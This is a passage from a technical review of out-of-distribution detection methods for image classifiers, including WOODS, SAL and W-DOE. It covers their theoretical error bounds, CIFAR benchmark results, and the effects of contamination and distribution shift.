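The evidence that new kinds of outlier produce these gains is weaker, because the paper reports two conflicting sets of results for random colour changes. The appendix figures in the table show an improvement over unmixed outliers. The main text gives 8.83% and 24.36%, which would mean that colour changes make performance worse. If the appendix is right, colour changes provide part of the benefit without altering what the pictures show.

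A test with fewer auxiliary outliers supports the claim about variety more directly. When Yao and colleagues used a tenth of the images but kept all 1,000 ImageNet classes, detection stayed fairly stable. When they took the same number of images from only 100 classes, every method did much worse. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably collect new kinds of outlier before more examples of the old ones.

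On a larger test with 200 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data, diverseMix had an average FPR95 of 53.1%, compared with 56.6% for outlier exposure. The gain came entirely from outliers unlike the in-distribution classes (48.6% compared with 55.0%). On outliers that resemble those classes, diverseMix was slightly worse (59.8% compared with 59.1%).

### WOODS: training on unlabelled deployment data

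A model in use receives a stream of inputs, some of them genuine deployment outliers. Nobody has labelled them, but the developer can store them at little cost. If a share $\pi$ are outliers, these wild data follow the distribution

$$D_W = (1-\pi)D_I + \pi D_O.$$

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, developed WOODS (Wild OOD detection sans Supervision) to learn from such a mixture. WOODS minimises the share of wild data that the detector accepts, while keeping the false-alarm rate on known in-distribution data below a limit and the classifier accurate.

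To see why this works, let $F$ be the false-alarm rate and $M_O$ the missed-outlier rate. The detector accepts a share

$$(1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi M_O$$

of the wild data. With $F$ fixed, the only way to lower this share is to miss fewer outliers. If $\pi = 0.1$, $F = 0.05$ and $M_O = 0.2$, the detector accepts 87.5% of wild data. Catching every outlier would lower that to 85.5%. The whole difference is only 2 percentage points, so an error of 1 point in the measured share corresponds to 10 points in the missed-outlier rate (author's own derivation).

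The same amplification appears in the guarantee, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove for a two-class classifier. The outlier loss is at most

$$\text{lowest loss possible under the constraints} + \frac{c}{\pi}(\epsilon_n+\epsilon_m),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\epsilon_n$ and $\epsilon_m$ are the sampling errors for $n$ in-distribution and $m$ wild inputs. This second term replaces the mismatch term $L\,W(D_O,D_A)$, and unlike that term it shrinks as the developer collects more data.

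It can still be large. With 25,000 inputs of each kind, $\pi = 0.1$ and a probability of 95%, the part that does not depend on the network's complexity is $0.39c$, while the loss itself cannot exceed 1 (author's own arithmetic). The paper concedes that the complexity part gives no useful limit for an unrestricted deep network, but argues that penalties on large weights and the requirement to classify accurately restrict the network in practice.

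Training starts from the existing classifier. The detector flags an input when its energy, the negative of the energy score, is above zero. WOODS replaces the count of errors with a smooth loss and turns each constraint into a penalty in the training objective. After each pass through the data, it updates the weight on each penalty and makes the penalty steeper if the network has broken the constraint by more than 0.05. That tolerance is generous for the false-alarm constraint, because the limit itself is only 0.05.

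Katz-Samuels and colleagues built the wild data by mixing half of the CIFAR training images with a collection of outliers. On CIFAR-100 with $\pi = 0.1$ and test outliers from the same collection, average FPR95 was 11.5% for WOODS, 18.9% for outlier exposure trained on the same wild data, and 59.6% for the best method that used only in-distribution data. A variant of WOODS with a small separate network for detection reached 7.8%.

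The wild training data had no labels, but the researchers used separate outliers from the same collection for validation. A developer with only the unlabelled stream would have to choose settings without such outliers.

### SAL: filtering before training

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAL (Separate And Learn), which picks out likely outliers from the wild data and then trains on them.

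1. Train a classifier on labelled in-distribution data and compute the average gradient of its loss with respect to the weights.
2. For each wild input, compute the gradient for the label that the classifier predicts, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the resulting vectors have the largest total squared length. Each input's filtering score is the squared length of its vector along $v$.
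4. Treat inputs above a threshold $T$ as candidate outliers, with $T$ set so that about 95% of in-distribution data fall below it.
5. Train a detector to separate in-distribution data from the candidates.

Suppose three wild inputs give the vectors (0.1, 0), (0, 0.2) and (3, 4). The third vector is by far the longest, so $v$ is close to its direction, (0.6, 0.8), and the scores are about 0.004, 0.03 and 25 (author's own example). Only the third input becomes a candidate outlier.

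#### The error bounds

The filter can remove genuine outliers or let in-distribution data through. Let $R_I^*$ be the lowest classification loss that any network can reach on in-distribution data, and let $b$ limit how fast the gradient can change as the weights change. With probability at least 0.9, and apart from sampling error, the two error rates satisfy

$$\text{in-distribution data kept} \le \frac{8bR_I^*}{T}, \qquad \text{outliers removed} \le \phi = \frac{\max\{0,\,1-u/\pi\}}{1-T/T_{\max}}.$$

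Here $T_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the filtering score. The separation $u$ is $0.98\,\eta^2\zeta^2 - 8bR_I^*$, where $\zeta$ measures the discrepancy between wild and in-distribution data, and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 for which the theorem's conditions hold. If the separation is at least as large as the share of outliers, $\phi$ is zero. Du and colleagues show that this is possible when

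$$\zeta \ge 2.011\sqrt{8bR_I^*} + 1.011\sqrt{\pi}.$$

Because $\zeta$ also depends on $\pi$, rare outliers don't necessarily make this condition easier to meet. If $\zeta$ measures the difference between average gradients, it equals $\pi G$, where $G$ is the difference between the average gradients of outliers and in-distribution data. Even with $R_I^* = 0$, $G$ must then be at least $1.011/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is 3.2 when 10% of wild data are outliers and 10.1 when 1% are (author's own derivation). Rarer outliers therefore have to be more distinctive for the filter to find them.

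A third theorem covers the trained detector. Let $R(g)$ be the sum of detector $g$'s expected losses on in-distribution data and outliers, and let $A$ be the largest possible loss on a single input. With probability at least 0.89, the trained detector $\hat g$ satisfies

$$R(\hat g) \le \min_g R(g) + \frac{3.5A\,\phi}{1-\phi} + \frac{9(1-\pi)A\,b\,R_I^*}{\pi(1-\phi)T} + \text{sampling error}.$$

The second term on the right accounts for outliers that the filter removed, and the third accounts for in-distribution data that it kept. Together with the sampling error, they replace the mismatch term. The factor $(1-\pi)/\pi$ rises from 9 to 99 when the share of outliers falls from 10% to 1%. The bound guarantees nothing once $\phi$ reaches 0.36, because the second term alone then equals the largest possible total, $2A$ (author's own calculation).

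The sampling error grows with the square root of the number of weights, as in the bound for DAL, so the theorem gives no usable number for a deep network.

#### What the filter achieves

With textures as the wild outliers, the filter kept 1.8% of in-distribution images and removed 17% of outliers on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it kept 3.7% and removed 30%. If a tenth of the wild images were outliers, as in the main experiments, about a third of the candidates on CIFAR-100 were in-distribution images after filtering, down from nine tenths before (author's own calculation).

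SAL then had an average FPR95 of 1.88% on CIFAR-100, with the same set-up as WOODS. Du and colleagues compare this with 7.80% for WOODS, the figure for its variant with a separate detection network. The Places365 collection accounts for 88% of that improvement (author's own calculation). Its FPR95 fell from 29.58% to 3.53%, while the house-number and LSUN results were already close to zero. Classification accuracy was 73.7%, against 75.2% for the WOODS variant.

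The quality of the filter matters. When Du and colleagues replaced the filtering score with GradNorm, an older score based on the length of a gradient, average FPR95 was 23.84%, worse than the 18.89% from outlier exposure on the unfiltered wild data.

### In-distribution data among the auxiliary outliers

Ordinary auxiliary sets can contain in-distribution data too. Yao and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, which include some of the classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained on small random crops, which are less likely to show a recognisable object from those classes.

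In the ideal case, such contamination leaves the ranking by density ratio unchanged, as shown earlier, but it brings the scores closer together. Suppose that 90% of the supposed outliers are in-distribution data and the outlier loss has a weight of 0.5. The ideal ten-class network then gives even a clear in-distribution image a confidence of only 0.72 (author's own calculation). Finite data and imperfect training can easily obscure the smaller gap between scores.

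In their contamination test for *W-DOE*, Wang and colleagues also ran a method they call "WOOD". They describe it as designed for wild outliers, so it is probably WOODS. The table gives FPR95 (%) for all three methods, with the probable mix-up of the dataset labels corrected.

| In-distribution share | CIFAR-100: outlier exposure | CIFAR-100: WOODS | CIFAR-100: W-DOE | CIFAR-10: outlier exposure | CIFAR-10: WOODS | CIFAR-10: W-DOE |
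|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.51 | 36.57 | 30.82 | 9.13 | 6.74 | 6.03 |
| 20% | 43.22 | 36.54 | 34.82 | 9.52 | 6.87 | 6.56 |
| 30% | 47.58 | 37.65 | 42.16 | 9.48 | 7.43 | 9.17 |
| 40% | 50.71 | 43.10 | 51.81 | 11.35 | 7.91 | 10.23 |
| 50% | 56.51 | 47.85 | 60.87 | 14.73 | 8.31 | 14.00 |

W-DOE is the best method when the in-distribution share is 10% or 20%, and WOODS is the best from 30% upwards. On CIFAR-100, W-DOE does worse than outlier exposure at 40% and 50%. Its FPR95 is 1.1 points higher at 40% and 4.4 points higher at 50%, and its AUROC is slightly lower at both. These results contradict Wang and colleagues' claim that W-DOE still beats outlier exposure as the in-distribution share grows.

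The worst-case search probably causes this. W-DOE's stand-in for regret exaggerates the high outlier loss of in-distribution images, so the search is likely to concentrate on these images, which should not be in the outlier data (author's own explanation).

Even 50% contamination is mild for deployment data. In the WOODS experiments with Tiny Images as the wild outliers, the in-distribution share ranged from 0% to 95%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 averaged over five other test collections was 75.4% for outlier exposure and 59.1% for WOODS at 95% contamination, compared with 45.0% and 46.6% at no contamination (averages calculated for this report). WOODS is therefore worth using for mixed data, but it has no advantage when the developer has clean outliers.

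### When the outliers change again

Both guarantees assume that future outliers come from the same distribution as those in the wild data. If new outliers follow a different distribution $D_N$, and the detector's loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, the duality argument adds $L\,W(D_N,D_O)$ to the WOODS bound (author's own derivation). The bound then has a mismatch term again, which now measures how far the outlier distribution has shifted since the wild data were collected.

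Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested this kind of change. The table gives FPR95 (%) on CIFAR-100 when outliers make up 10% of the wild data. The wild outliers in the middle column are Tiny Images.

| Test outliers | Energy score, no outlier training | WOODS, different wild outliers | WOODS, same wild outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.82 | 71.67 | 0.52 |
| LSUN, resized | 79.47 | 59.27 | 0.38 |
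| LSUN, cropped | 35.32 | 15.03 | 0.93 |
| Textures | 79.41 | 61.38 | 17.92 |
| Places365 | 80.56 | 64.19 | 37.90 |
| Average | 72.12 | 54.31 | 11.53 |

Wild outliers from a different source still help, but most of the benefit disappears. Mismatch does not explain the whole difference, because the detector trained on Tiny Images also misses 55.5% of outliers from Tiny Images itself. The Tiny Images outliers closely resemble CIFAR-100, so they are harder to separate from the in-distribution part of the mixture. The networks in the middle column also trained for half as long as those in the last column.

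The developer can't easily tell from the stream when the detector has gone out of date. Suppose outliers make up 10% of inputs, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and the detector catches every outlier, so it accepts 85.5% of inputs. If the accepted share rises to 92.5%, the detector may have begun to miss 70% of outliers. But the share would rise by the same amount if the detector still caught every outlier and outliers had fallen to 2.6% of inputs (author's own calculation). Checking a sample of accepted inputs by hand would distinguish the two cases.

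Changes in the in-distribution data cause a different problem. After a change of camera, ordinary images may look unlike the labelled training images. Flagging them lowers the share of wild data that WOODS accepts, and it doesn't break the limit on false alarms because that limit covers only the old images. Retraining on the new stream could therefore train the detector to reject valid inputs (author's own argument). Adding some labelled images from the new camera to the in-distribution sample would prevent this.

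The experiments do not test this problem because in both papers the in-distribution part of the wild data comes from the CIFAR training set. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates detectors for plant-disease classifiers, also builds its wild data for WOODS from existing collections, combining plant images held out from training with part of ImageNet-O, a set of outlier photographs. A stream of data from a deployed system would be a harder test because the share of outliers, their kinds and the in-distribution images could all change at once.
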